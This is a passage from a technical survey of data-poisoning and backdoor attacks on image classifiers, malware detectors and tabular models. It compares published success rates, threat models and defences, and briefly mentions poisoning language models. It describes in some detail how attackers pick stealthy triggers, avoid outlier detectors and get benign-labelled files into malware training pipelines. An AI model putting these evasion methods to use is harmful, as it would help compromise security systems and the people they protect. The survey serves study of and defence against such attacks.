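**The optimiser** is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same step size, whereas Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter based on its recent gradients. Even with the same data, the two can produce networks with different features. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their tables support this only for Convex Polytope. With augmentation, that attack succeeded 37% of the time against networks pretrained with Adam and 12% against those pretrained with SGD. The paper's main text gives 19%, which matches neither figure.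 Feature collision did slightly better against SGD, at 51% compared with 42%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The architecture mattered most for the two attacks first tested on AlexNet variants. Feature collision almost stopped working on ResNet-18. The victim retrains every layer in this attack, and a deeper network may separate the poison from the target more easily in its early layers. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the attacker knew that the victim used ResNet-18, and to 2% when the attacker had made the poisons with AlexNet. Retraining the early layers can't explain this drop, because the victim retrains only the last layer. ResNet-18's features may be harder to imitate with small pixel changes.

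A tighter perturbation bound limits how far the attacker can move an image in feature space. Feature collision originally had no bound, only a penalty on large changes, so a bound of 8/255 reduced its success the most. The clean-label backdoor also fell to 10%, probably because weaker changes make the network rely less on the patch. In the retest, the bound also applied to the patch, so the patch could be only faintly visible in the training images.

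For three of the attacks, the row for a feature extractor pretrained on other data changes both the pretraining data and the architecture. The original experiments on feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor used CIFAR-10 for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small images in 100 other classes. Only Convex Polytope succeeded more often than in its original setting, and the published paper concludes that realistic fine-tuning may be less vulnerable. But all three attacks succeeded more often than they did on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. Feature collision rose from 4% to 16%, Convex Polytope from 88% to 100%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor from 18% to 25%. The first version of the paper had concluded that realistic fine-tuning is vulnerable. The second comparison is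 fairer because it keeps the architecture the same, although the hidden-trigger difference is small enough to be chance.

The flipped-target test represents an attacker who does not know exactly what the camera will record. A mirror image is a crude substitute for a new photograph of the same object, but the fall in success rate from 92% to 7% is large enough to take seriously. The backdoors were similarly sensitive to the choice of patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a 3-by-3 patch and 33% with a 5-by-5 one. The clean-label backdoor succeeded only 2% of the time when it used the hidden-trigger patch, shrunk to the clean-label attack's usual size.

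### Distorted images with correct labels

Schwarzschild and colleagues print two poisoned images that a person would not accept under their labels, though all four attacks are supposed to produce images that pass this test. Feature collision made a cat unrecognisable, and Convex Polytope covered a plane in heavy noise. Convex Polytope's original bound let each pixel change by up to 25.5/255, a tenth of the full range. If a reviewer would delete such an image, the attack does not meet the definition of clean-label, and its success rate is weak evidence of how it would work against a victim whose data someone checks.

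They also concede that escaping automated detection may matter more in many settings than looking natural. Human reviewers may also be less of an obstacle than their argument suggests. According to *SAGE*, Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional annotators to inspect data from 16 attacks, and the annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels, which is close to chance. An 8/255 bound may therefore be stricter than an attacker needs, but a picture that no longer shows a cat is still a poor test of a clean-label attack.

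### Why the poisoning rate is a poor measure

Most papers give the attacker's budget as a share of the training set. To test whether this is enough to compare attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the poisoning rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images, with about 50 trials for most sizes:

| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
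|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The poisoning rate alone does not determine success, since results within a column can change sharply as the dataset grows. Convex Polytope goes from always working to failing three times out of four, while the clean-label backdoor goes from nearly useless to the strongest of the four attacks. A network trained from scratch on 500 images learns little of anything, and it apparently needs several hundred examples to learn the patch. For Convex Polytope, five poisons are already enough to surround the target in a small dataset, and the 495 added in the larger one may not make up for the thousands of extra clean images.

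These experiments used a different network and training procedure for each attack, so Schwarzschild and colleagues retested all the attacks with the same network and training procedure. With 25 poisons among 2,500 images, Convex Polytope succeeded 33% of the time and feature collision 22%. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, the rates were 4% and 18%. Two teams that both poisoned 1% of their data could therefore rank these attacks in opposite orders if their datasets differed in size.

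The number of poisons alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds either, since Convex Polytope did worse with a hundred times as many. The number needed depends on how the attack works and how much clean data counteracts it. In later experiments on language models, for example, a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough even as the training data grew. A threat model should therefore include the number of poisons, the size of the dataset and the share of the affected class that is poisoned.

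Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated what share of a class an outsider might control by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counting how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied from 5 images for frogs to 14 for dogs. The researchers therefore regard 10% of a class as a large budget. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, 10% of one class is 0.01% of the images, far less than researchers usually assume in their experiments.

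### Results under the same rules

The benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 random choices of target and base images, with a perturbation bound of 8/255. In the two fine-tuning tests, the victim adapts a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker knows the parameters of a ResNet-18. The victim uses that same network in the white-box test, and VGG11 and MobileNetV2 in the black-box test. In the third test, the victim trains from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and the score is the average over ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

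The published version includes Bullseye Polytope and *Witches' Brew*, the gradient-matching attack. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard, which gives these results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | White-box | Black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
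| *Witches' Brew* | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The paper's appendix gives lower fine-tuning scores for four of the attacks, including 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope in the white-box test, but Bullseye Polytope scores far higher than the other attacks in both sets of results. Scores of a few percent may mean that the poison had no effect. A clean ResNet-18 fine-tuned on this little data misclassifies about 20% of test images, so a random image has roughly a 2% chance of being assigned to the attacker's class without any poisoning.

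Bullseye Polytope still worked when the attacker knew the feature extractor and the victim kept it. *Witches' Brew* still worked when the victim trained from scratch, but its average combines very different success rates: 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The ResNet-18 and VGG11 results matched those Geiping and colleagues had reported at the same bound. The 90% in their paper came from a bound twice as large.

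On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope had a success rate of 100% in the white-box test and 10.5% in the black-box test. When the victim model was trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and *Witches' Brew* 32%. The error margins imply only about 25 trials each, too few to say which is better. None of the other attacks exceeded 4% from scratch.

The black-box scores are low partly because of the benchmark's rules, which gave the attacker only one surrogate even though Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope were designed for several. When Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker use several surrogates and poison 250 of the 2,500 images, the black-box rate rose from 5% to 37% for Convex Polytope and from 17% to 69% for feature collision. However, 250 images make up an entire class, far more than an outsider is likely to control.

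### Retests in 2025 and 2026

*SAGE* follows the benchmark's settings for three of the targeted attacks, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 20 trials each. Without any defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and feature collision in only 15–35%, depending on the perturbation bound. This agrees with the 2021 ranking. Gradient matching did better than before, succeeding in 75% of trials with a bound of 8/255 and 95% with 16/255. Even with so few trials, the difference between 45% and 75% on ResNet-18 is unlikely to be due to chance. Details of how the attacker made the poisons or how the victim trained may again be responsible.

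*SAGE* also tested newer backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels, each poisoning 10% of one class, or 1% of the dataset. The victims were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with SGD, flips and crops, the conditions under which the older backdoors had failed. Narcissus, which prepares its trigger without the victim's training set, succeeded on 91% of triggered images. Three versions of Wicked Oddities, which selects the most useful images to poison, succeeded on 90–94%. These attacks used their inventors' settings instead of the benchmark's bound and patch size, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 2021 scores. They still show that ordinary training practices do not protect a victim from such backdoors in general.

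An attack with a low average success rate can also work well against some targets. Xu and colleagues tested the benchmark's attacks on VGG13, a network similar to VGG11, trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, which had averaged 2.3% in the 2021 test, succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the images that clean networks learned least reliably, but never on those they learned most reliably. A clean network may have misclassified some of these images in the same way, but the results suggest that the choice of target can make a seemingly useless attack dangerous.

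Qin's *APBench* similarly compared nine availability attacks against eight defences and four kinds of augmentation. It concluded that these attacks are clearly inadequate for protecting people's privacy.

### Possible in principle, or a practical threat?

The first version of the benchmark paper concluded that many poisoning attacks pose no practical threat. An obvious reply is that a paper introducing an attack only has to show that the attack is possible. Shafahi and colleagues set out to show that a correctly labelled picture could change how another picture is classified, and failures on ResNet-18 don't refute this. The published version largely reflects this view. It describes the original papers as valuable prototypes and adds that comparisons under equal conditions are also needed.

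The experiments do show that a headline success rate does not measure the danger to a typical victim, since a rate of 92% fell to 4% with a newer network. But low rates in these tests do not show that a typical victim is safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a few fixed methods, mostly without letting the attacker adapt to each change, and later attacks succeeded where those had failed. An attacker may also accept low odds. If a failed attempt leaves behind only some altered pictures that nobody notices, an 8% chance of getting a particular bag past a scanner may be worth taking.

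Researchers who borrow a threat model from these papers therefore adopt its assumptions about the victim as well as the attacker. A threat model based on feature collision, for instance, includes a victim who uses a weak network, trains without augmentation and later presents exactly the target image that the attacker had. None of the six questions covers how the victim trains, although changing the network or adding flips and crops could matter more than the attacker's budget.

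In another domain, these conditions may favour either the attacker or the defender. Programs can't be flipped or cropped like photographs, so a malware detector may lack a step that greatly weakened the image attacks, and an attack could do better than the benchmark suggests. The 8/255 bound transfers even less well. Schwarzschild and colleagues adopted it because it was common in research on evasion, without measuring what a reviewer of training images would notice.

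## Malware detectors: StingRay and explanation-guided backdoors

An attacker who poisons an image classifier knows its features, which are pixels, and a person can check each picture's label by looking at it. Neither is true of a malware detector. The company that builds the detector chooses which facts about a program the classifier receives, such as the permissions the program requests, and can keep this choice secret. The labels usually come from antivirus software.

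### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, pointed out that terms such as "black-box" hide differences of this kind. In one earlier paper, a black-box attacker knows how the classifier represents its inputs, and in another the attacker has only the raw data. They proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

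- **Features:** which features does the attacker know about, and with what exact values?
- **Algorithm:** does the attacker know the type of classifier, the training procedure and the parameters?
- **Instances:** how much of the training data does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good surrogate?
- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker change, and what else changes with them?

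Image researchers rarely consider leverage, because an attacker who can edit a picture can usually change any pixel. A security software company can limit an attacker's leverage by using features from sources that outsiders don't control.

To test the model, Suciu and colleagues developed StingRay, a targeted attack that keeps the correct labels. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to classify a malicious Android app as benign. StingRay starts from benign apps that resemble this target and adds a few of the target's features to each. Together these altered apps move the decision boundary, although none of them looks much like the target. The attacker leaves out any altered app that would noticeably harm the classifier's general performance, and keeps adding apps until a surrogate classifies the target as benign. The image version works much like feature collision.

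The Android target was Drebin, a linear SVM that describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set, each with about ten copied features. When the attacker had full knowledge, half of 1,717 attacks succeeded, using 77 apps on average, and the detector's overall performance fell by about 1%. The image target was a small CIFAR-10 network already trained on clean images. With up to 64 poisons, 70% of 100 attacks succeeded.

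### Which missing knowledge mattered most

Suciu and colleagues then weakened the attacker along one dimension at a time. An attempt counts as a success in this table only if it worked on the attacker's surrogate and then on the victim:

| What the attacker lacked | Images | Android malware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Knowledge of the algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
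| Part of the training data | 68% | 27% |
| The original data, with similar data as a partial or full substitute | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| The ability to change some features | 70–78% | 32% |

Limited knowledge of the features hurt the malware attack by far the most. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded only 3% of the time. The second attacker would also have greatly overestimated the success rate, because 79% of the attacks worked on the surrogate model.

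On images, no kind of missing knowledge lowered the success rate by more than eight percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in 100 attempts. The ranking therefore did not carry over from one task to the other. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the middle of a picture is often enough to recognise a dog, whereas a single permission may be the only sign of what an app does. The tests also differed in how the models were trained, since the image network was only updated with poisoned data, while the malware detector was trained from scratch.

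Suciu and colleagues conclude that secret features and limited leverage were the two most effective obstacles in the malware test, but their results support the claim about secret features better than the one about leverage. Limiting leverage by letting the attacker change only features from the app's manifest, the file that lists what an app needs, lowered the success rate from 50% to 32%. Not knowing the algorithm lowered it about as much, and having only a tenth of the training data lowered it more. The rate fell to 12% only when the attacker was limited to manifest features and also had just 1% of the data.

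Two other security tasks give stronger evidence that leverage matters. One classifier predicts from Twitter posts and public databases whether criminals will exploit a software vulnerability. The attacker could post tweets about known vulnerabilities but couldn't add new vulnerabilities to the database, and succeeded only 6% of the time even with full knowledge. The other classifier predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the features that come from blacklists, and 5% of the time when the attacker could influence few. Both classifiers were much less accurate than Drebin, so these rates may not apply to more accurate ones.

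### From a feature vector to a working program

An attacker who calculates new pixel values can save them as a picture, but a new feature vector for a program may not correspond to any real program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes the feature space, where the classifier works, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. Its conditions for a valid change include that the attacker is able to make it, that the program still does what it did before, and that the result looks plausible. Changing the program can also alter features the attacker didn't intend to change, which the paper calls side-effect features.

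Consider a detector whose three features count the sections in a program file, the sections that the program can write to, and the web addresses in the file. Each feature ranges from 0 to 10, and one program has the vector (5, 2, 3). An image-style attack with a bound of 8/255 of that range can move each feature by up to 0.31, for example to (4.69, 2.31, 2.69). These counts must be whole numbers, and rounding them gives (5, 2, 3) again, so the change disappears.

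Suppose the attacker instead takes a whole step in each direction and aims for (4, 3, 2), which requires fewer sections and web addresses but more writable sections. Deleting sections may remove code that the program needs, and deleting a web address may cut the program off from its server. Adding a writable section is safer, but it gives (6, 3, 3). The number of writable sections has risen as intended, but the total number of sections has also risen when it should have fallen, and the number of web addresses has not changed.

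Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, met these problems with real Windows programs. They used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each program by 2,351 features. Most are hashed, meaning a formula sorts things like the text in a file into a fixed number of bins. The formula is practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker can't work out how to edit the file to get a chosen value. That left 35 features, but many of those depended on one another, like the section counts in the example, so the attacker could set only 17 independently.

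On Android, the attacker was allowed only to add entries to the manifest's lists of permissions and hardware. An app usually still runs if it requests a permission it never uses, but it may fail without one it needs.

Even changes chosen this carefully damaged some programs. Severi and colleagues tried to add each of two triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious Windows programs, then ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing behaviour. Between a fifth and a third of the programs could not be modified, mostly because they were already larger than the file size the trigger required. Of the malicious programs that were modified, only 61–66% still behaved maliciously. These results slightly overstate the damage, because the sandbox had also classified 7 of the 100 original malicious programs as benign.

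### Labels from outside scanners

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker might train the whole model. Severi and colleagues argue that this rarely fits security companies, which prefer to control training themselves. But these companies need millions of programs for training, and they get many of them from services where anyone can upload a file. The service runs several antivirus engines on each upload, and their verdicts determine the label. An attacker can therefore contribute files but cannot choose their labels.

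In image research, clean labels are an extra requirement that makes an attack harder to notice, but here they are necessary because the attacker has to upload benign programs that are still labeled "benign" after the change. In the sandbox test, all the benign programs that took the trigger kept that label, and two commercial antivirus products did not change their verdict on any of them.

Suciu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines. They planned 25,482 altered Android apps but could not build valid files for 5,850. Another 7,785 came from apps that Drebin's data listed as benign but VirusTotal now labelled malicious. Of the remaining 11,847, 89% kept their benign label.

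A "correct" label is less stable for malware than for pictures, because antivirus engines change their verdicts as they learn about new malware. Detection thresholds also vary. The two Android studies that used VirusTotal labels called an app malicious after two or four detections, while EMBER required at least 40. Whether an attack counts as clean-label depends partly on the threshold.

### Triggers chosen by explanation methods

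A backdoor suits malware authors better than a targeted attack because one trigger can protect many programs. The trigger is a set of features with particular values. To choose them, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. It divides the score for a program among the features:

$$\text{score}(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j} \phi_j,$$

where $\phi_0$ is a baseline and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$. A positive contribution pushes the decision towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". Adding up the contributions over many programs shows which features have the most influence. This works for any type of classifier, including decision trees, which have no gradient for an attacker to follow.

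"Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers" compares two kinds of trigger. The first combines influential features with values that are rare or only weakly associated with the class, so little of the other training data counteracts the poisoned programs. The second uses only values that occur together in real benign programs. More of the existing data counteracts this trigger, but it is harder to detect.

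The attacks poisoned benign programs and left the labels alone. Success here means that the backdoored model classified a triggered malicious program as benign although the clean model had recognised it:

| Victim and trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees, any 8 features | 0.25% | 69% |
| Windows, decision trees, any 8 features | 1% | 97% |
| Windows, decision trees, 17 editable features, attacker can only query the model | 1% | 55% |
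| Windows, decision trees, 17 editable features, values that blend in | 1% | 17% |
| PDF files, random forest, 30 editable features | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android, linear SVM, 30 features that the attacker can only add | 2% | 57% |

In the unrestricted tests on Windows programs, accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. One per cent of the training set was 6,000 programs.

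Restricting the attacker to the editable features seems to have weakened the attack by more than the slight loss Severi and colleagues describe. On the decision trees, the success rate was almost 100% with 16 features of any kind, but not much more than half with the 17 editable ones. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made up for most of this. The Windows rates also exclude programs that stopped working or could not take the trigger, so such a backdoor would protect a smaller share of existing malware than those rates. An attacker writing new malware could narrow this gap by designing it to fit the trigger.

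Adding more poisoned programs did not always make the attack more successful. Against a neural network, with a trigger of 16 features from the first group, the success rate fell from 79% to 46% as the number of poisoned programs rose from 3,000 to 12,000. Trigger size mattered more, and with 128 features the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

These backdoors needed less of the victim's training data than StingRay did. An attacker with a fifth of it did almost as well as one with all of it. StingRay has to move the boundary past one particular app, and the training examples around that app determine how far it must move. A backdoor that works on many programs probably depends less on the examples around any one of them. But Severi and colleagues always assumed that the attacker knows the victim's features, which they list as a limitation. Knowing the features mattered most in the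 FAIL experiments, so these success rates don't apply to a detector with secret features.

They also tested defences. Isolation Forest, a method for detecting unusual data points, removed all 6,000 poisoned programs of the first kind, but also removed 11,000 to 15,000 clean ones. It worked only when run on the 32 most important features. It found at most 204 of the 6,000 when the triggers imitated real benign programs. Spectral signatures, a method from image research, removed 45,000 clean programs each time and never found more than 962 poisoned ones.

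### A backdoor for one malware family

A backdoor that protects any malware changes the model more than the attacker needs. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed that malware authors have little reason to protect other people's programs, and designed a trigger that works only together with features shared by one malware family. The model should still classify other malware with the same trigger as malicious.

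The dataset contained 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Across ten target families, its success rate ranged from 74% to 98%, but the trigger also helped 9% to 66% of other malware evade detection. The attack was least selective when the target family resembled malware in general.

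Yang and colleagues then built the triggers from pieces of code in benign apps. They could find code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, and each piece could add other features as a side effect. These limits reduced the attack's success rate less than the restrictions in the Windows experiments did. For the three families they tested, the rate fell from 98% to 93%, from 95% to 92% and from 93% to 79%.

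The selective backdoor's main advantage is that it is harder to detect. The defence MNTD trains thousands of clean and deliberately backdoored models, then trains another classifier to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its detection score was 0.919 against the explanation-guided attack but close to 0.5 against the selective backdoor, even when the defender knew which features the attacker could use. Part of the difference may be due to the poisoning rate, which was 4% for the explanation-guided attack in that test and 0.1–0.2% for the selective one.

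Neural Cleanse also failed, because it searches for a trigger that works on every input, and a malware detector has only two classes to compare.

Yang and colleagues split their apps into training and test sets at random, not by date. A real detector has to classify malware that appeared after its training, so the trigger may work less well on later versions of a family. The survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) adds that Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every family and tested only Android apps. It calls for defences that adapt to selective backdoors.

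### Retests and defences up to 2026

Recent work has looked at which benign programs the attacker poisons. According to *RAMP* (2026), which proposes an attack of this kind, earlier studies found that poisoning works better with programs that are hard to learn or that resemble malware.

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of benign programs to poison matters. They repeated the explanation-guided attack on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER, poisoning 1% of the training data. When they chose the benign programs at random, the two strongest of the older triggers succeeded 70–78% of the time on the 2018 data but only 15–16% on the 2024 data. When they chose programs that resembled malware, the success rate was 98–99% on both. The low success rates on the 2024 data are therefore not evidence that newer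 detectors are safe.

The strongest triggers were also the easiest to detect, and Isolation Forest caught nearly all of the examples poisoned with them. But the trade-off between strength and stealth was weaker than the earlier results suggested. A trigger that accounted for which feature values occur together succeeded 79% of the time on the 2018 data and 99% on the 2024 data, while Isolation Forest caught only 1% and 10% of its poisoned examples, respectively. Utomo and colleagues ran each test three times and changed only feature vectors. They did not check whether working programs could carry these triggers, so the success rates are best read as upper limits.

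Defenders now have more options than in 2020. Utomo and colleagues cite methods that clean the data by comparing the predictions of several models, training in stages or grouping similar programs. *PBP* (2024) instead tries to remove the backdoor from a trained malware classifier. The retest included only three older filters, so it doesn't show whether the newer defences would stop the quieter triggers.

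### The six questions for malware detectors

1. **Who can insert data?** Anyone who can upload a file to a service from which security companies collect programs. For the predictor of exploited vulnerabilities, an outsider can influence existing examples but not add any.

2. **How much?** StingRay used 77 apps on average and at most 0.5% of the training set. The explanation-guided attacks mostly used 0.25% to 4%, which on EMBER is 1,500 to 24,000 programs. The selective backdoor needed about 100 apps.

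3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** No. Antivirus engines assign them, and their verdicts can change after the attacker has uploaded the file.

4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** The backdoor attacks assume knowledge of the features, and StingRay mostly failed without it. Surrogates can replace the victim's model at some cost, and a sample of the data was often enough for the backdoors.

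5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** The program still has to run, and the scanners must not change their verdict. The usual limit is the number of features that change, since a bound on the size of each change has little meaning for yes-or-no features.

6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** Not for StingRay. A backdoor needs the trigger in the malicious program, which is easier to arrange than a sticker on a road sign because the attacker usually controls that program. The difficulty is to add the trigger without breaking it.

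## Tabular data: backdoors in tables of mixed features

Each row of a table describes one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column records one kind of fact about it, as either a number or a category such as occupation. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, point out several differences from images. The order of the columns carries no information, so a trigger can't have a shape, as a patch on a photograph does. The columns also have no common scale. A bound of 8/255 of the range would let an age between 17 and 90 change by about two years but would not allow any change in marital status. A single column can also determine the model's prediction, which a single pixel rarely does.

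A reviewer cannot rely on a quick look at tabular data, as they can with a photograph, because it is hard to say whether a loan applicant with a different income should still get the same label.

A trigger in a table is a chosen value in one or more columns.

### An impossible age and an unusual working week

The Adult Census Income dataset lists facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours for 32,561 people. A classifier trained on it predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose ages in the data run from 17 to 90 and weekly hours from 1 to 99, and an attacker wants the classifier to label triggered rows as high earners.

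| Row | Age | Weekly hours | Occupation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 40 | Clerical | Up to $50,000 |
| Out-of-range trigger | 97.3 | 40 | Clerical | Over $50,000 |
| Rare but plausible trigger | 38 | 67 | Clerical | Over $50,000 |

The trigger age of 97.3 exceeds the maximum in the clean data by 10% of the range. No clean row has this value, so the model can easily learn to associate it with the target label, but a check for out-of-range values finds every poisoned row at once.

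A 67-hour work week passes the same check. If only 30 clean rows have this value and the attacker poisons 1% of the data, or 326 rows, about 92% of the rows with 67 hours will have the attacker's label. Relying on this value therefore helps the model fit the training data. A defender could still notice the trigger by counting how often each value occurs, since 67 would appear 356 times instead of 30. An attacker can avoid this spike by triggering the backdoor with a combination of values that are each common but rarely occur together.

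### Tabdoor: common values in three columns

Pleiter and colleagues tested out-of-range triggers and combinations of common values in an attack called Tabdoor. Their attacker has the training data but doesn't know the victim's model. To choose the trigger columns, the attacker trains five classifiers on clean data and averages their scores for how much each column influences the prediction.

The attacked models were three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), a hybrid network called DeepFM, and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The main datasets covered forest types, simulated particle collisions, loans and astronomical objects.

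When the trigger was an out-of-range value in one column, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for a success rate near 100% in all but one case, even in the least effective column. At lower rates the choice of column mattered, and a poor choice could require at least twenty times as much poisoned data as a good one. Xie and colleagues had earlier recommended unimportant columns, but Pleiter and colleagues found no consistent rule across datasets. Columns in which most values lie close together worked better than columns with evenly spread values, probably because a value just outside the range is then much further from the typical value.

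The in-range trigger sets the three most important columns to their most common values. Pleiter and colleagues checked that no clean row already had this combination. The attack needed up to 3% poisoned rows, and against SAINT on the astronomical data it still averaged only 90% success. Setting each column to its minimum instead is more conspicuous, but it usually gave nearly 100% success with at most 0.4% of rows poisoned.

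In the clean-label variant, the attacker puts an out-of-range value only in rows that already belong to the target class. The corresponding image attack largely failed until Turner and colleagues made the images harder to classify. On tables, the attack's success rate exceeded 90% in most tests without that step, possibly because the features in many tables predict the labels poorly. Clean models were right only about 67% of the time on the loan data, so a model could use the trigger to avoid errors it would make with the other columns alone. The attack was weaker on the forest data, where clean accuracy was about 95%. TabNet needed 121 poisoned rows with correct labels on that data, compared with 37 with false labels.

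Some of the success rates overstate the effect of the poison. On the particle data, the in-range trigger made even a clean model predict the target class in most cases. Triggers in important columns generally have this problem, because changing those columns can legitimately change the answer.

### CatBack: gradients for categories

Tabdoor used only numerical columns. A gradient can tell an attacker to increase an age slightly, but there is no slight increase from "clerical" to "sales". Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, get around this by giving every category a number based on how often it occurs:

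$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1},$$

where $c$ is the category's count and $c_{\max}$ is the count of the most common category in that column. In their example, categories A and B each occur 50 times, C occurs 30 times and D 20 times. A and B both get 0, C gets 0.408 and D gets 0.612. To separate the tie, the method moves B to 0.01. A lookup table converts the numbers back into categories.

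The attacker trains a model on the converted table and looks for one change $\delta$ to add to every row. The search minimises

$$-\log f_t(x+\delta) + \beta \lVert x + \delta - m \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert x + \delta - m \rVert_2^2,$$

averaged over rows from other classes. Here $f_t$ is the model's confidence in the target class, $m$ holds the most common value of each column, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two penalties. The attacker keeps each result within its column's range and rounds category numbers to the nearest valid one. If $\delta$ lowers D's 0.612 by 0.25, for example, the result of 0.362 is closest to C. Finally, the attacker changes the labels and converts the table back, so the victim receives ordinary categories.

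Tajalli and colleagues say that the first penalty limits the number of columns that change, but as written it pulls rows towards the most common values, which may mean changing more columns. The distance between two categories also depends only on their frequencies, so a small gradient step can change the meaning substantially.

With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests on five datasets. It also worked on XGBoost, which has no gradient for the attacker to follow, when the attacker computed $\delta$ with TabNet. With 2% poisoned, it succeeded 97–100% of the time on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial training service, which gave no warning. An attacker with only a tenth of the data succeeded at least 99% of the time on the three largest datasets, but 52–83% of the time on a small dataset about bank customers.

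Tajalli and colleagues compared the attack with Tabdoor's in-range version and with a simple adaptation of BadNets that uses random in-range values. All three were close to 100% on most of the larger datasets. The differences appeared on the two smaller ones:

| Trigger, 2% of rows poisoned | Census, neural networks | Census, XGBoost | Bank, neural networks | Bank, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
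| Random values (BadNets) | 53–88% | 100% | 73–96% | 99.7% |
| Common values (Tabdoor) | 2–17% | 19% | 24–78% | 99.3% |
| Gradient-based (CatBack) | 93–100% | 99.5% | 88–100% | 97.3% |

Tabdoor's low scores may partly reflect the test conditions. Its inventors, who include all three of CatBack's, had found that it sometimes needs a 3% poisoning rate. The census table also has just five numerical columns, and most people in it have no capital gains or losses. Many clean rows may therefore already contain the trigger, in which case the model would not learn to link it to the attacker's label. The random values beat CatBack on XGBoost in both datasets, so using the gradient doesn't always improve the attack.

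Tajalli and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison omits two earlier attacks, one because its models and poisoning rates were too different, and the other because its inventors had released no code and the results could not be reproduced. CatBack searches for changes that already fool a clean model, but the main results start at a poisoning rate of 1%, so they don't show how many triggered rows would have been misclassified without poisoning.

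### What "unnoticeable" means for a row

Neither paper has an accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a row is, so both rely on valid values and outlier detectors. CatBack does well by this standard. On the census data, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows as suspicious, but none of the 520 poisoned rows was among them, probably because the penalties make poisoned rows more ordinary than average. DBSCAN, which looks for rows outside dense clusters, found 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones.

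Valid values can still form an implausible row. The census table has separate columns for sex and family relationship, and nothing in CatBack's method prevents it from producing a row that lists a person as both female and a husband. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a good measure would combine how similar each value is to the original with a score for how well the relationships between columns are preserved. They leave that score unspecified because it depends on the dataset and may require an expert. For example, a doctor might spot an impossible pair of test results that a general outlier detector would miss.

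Whether a poisoned row is "unnoticeable" depends on who checks the data and what they know. The same row can pass or fail depending on whether the check is a column-by-column check, a count of values or a specialist's review.

### Image defences on tables

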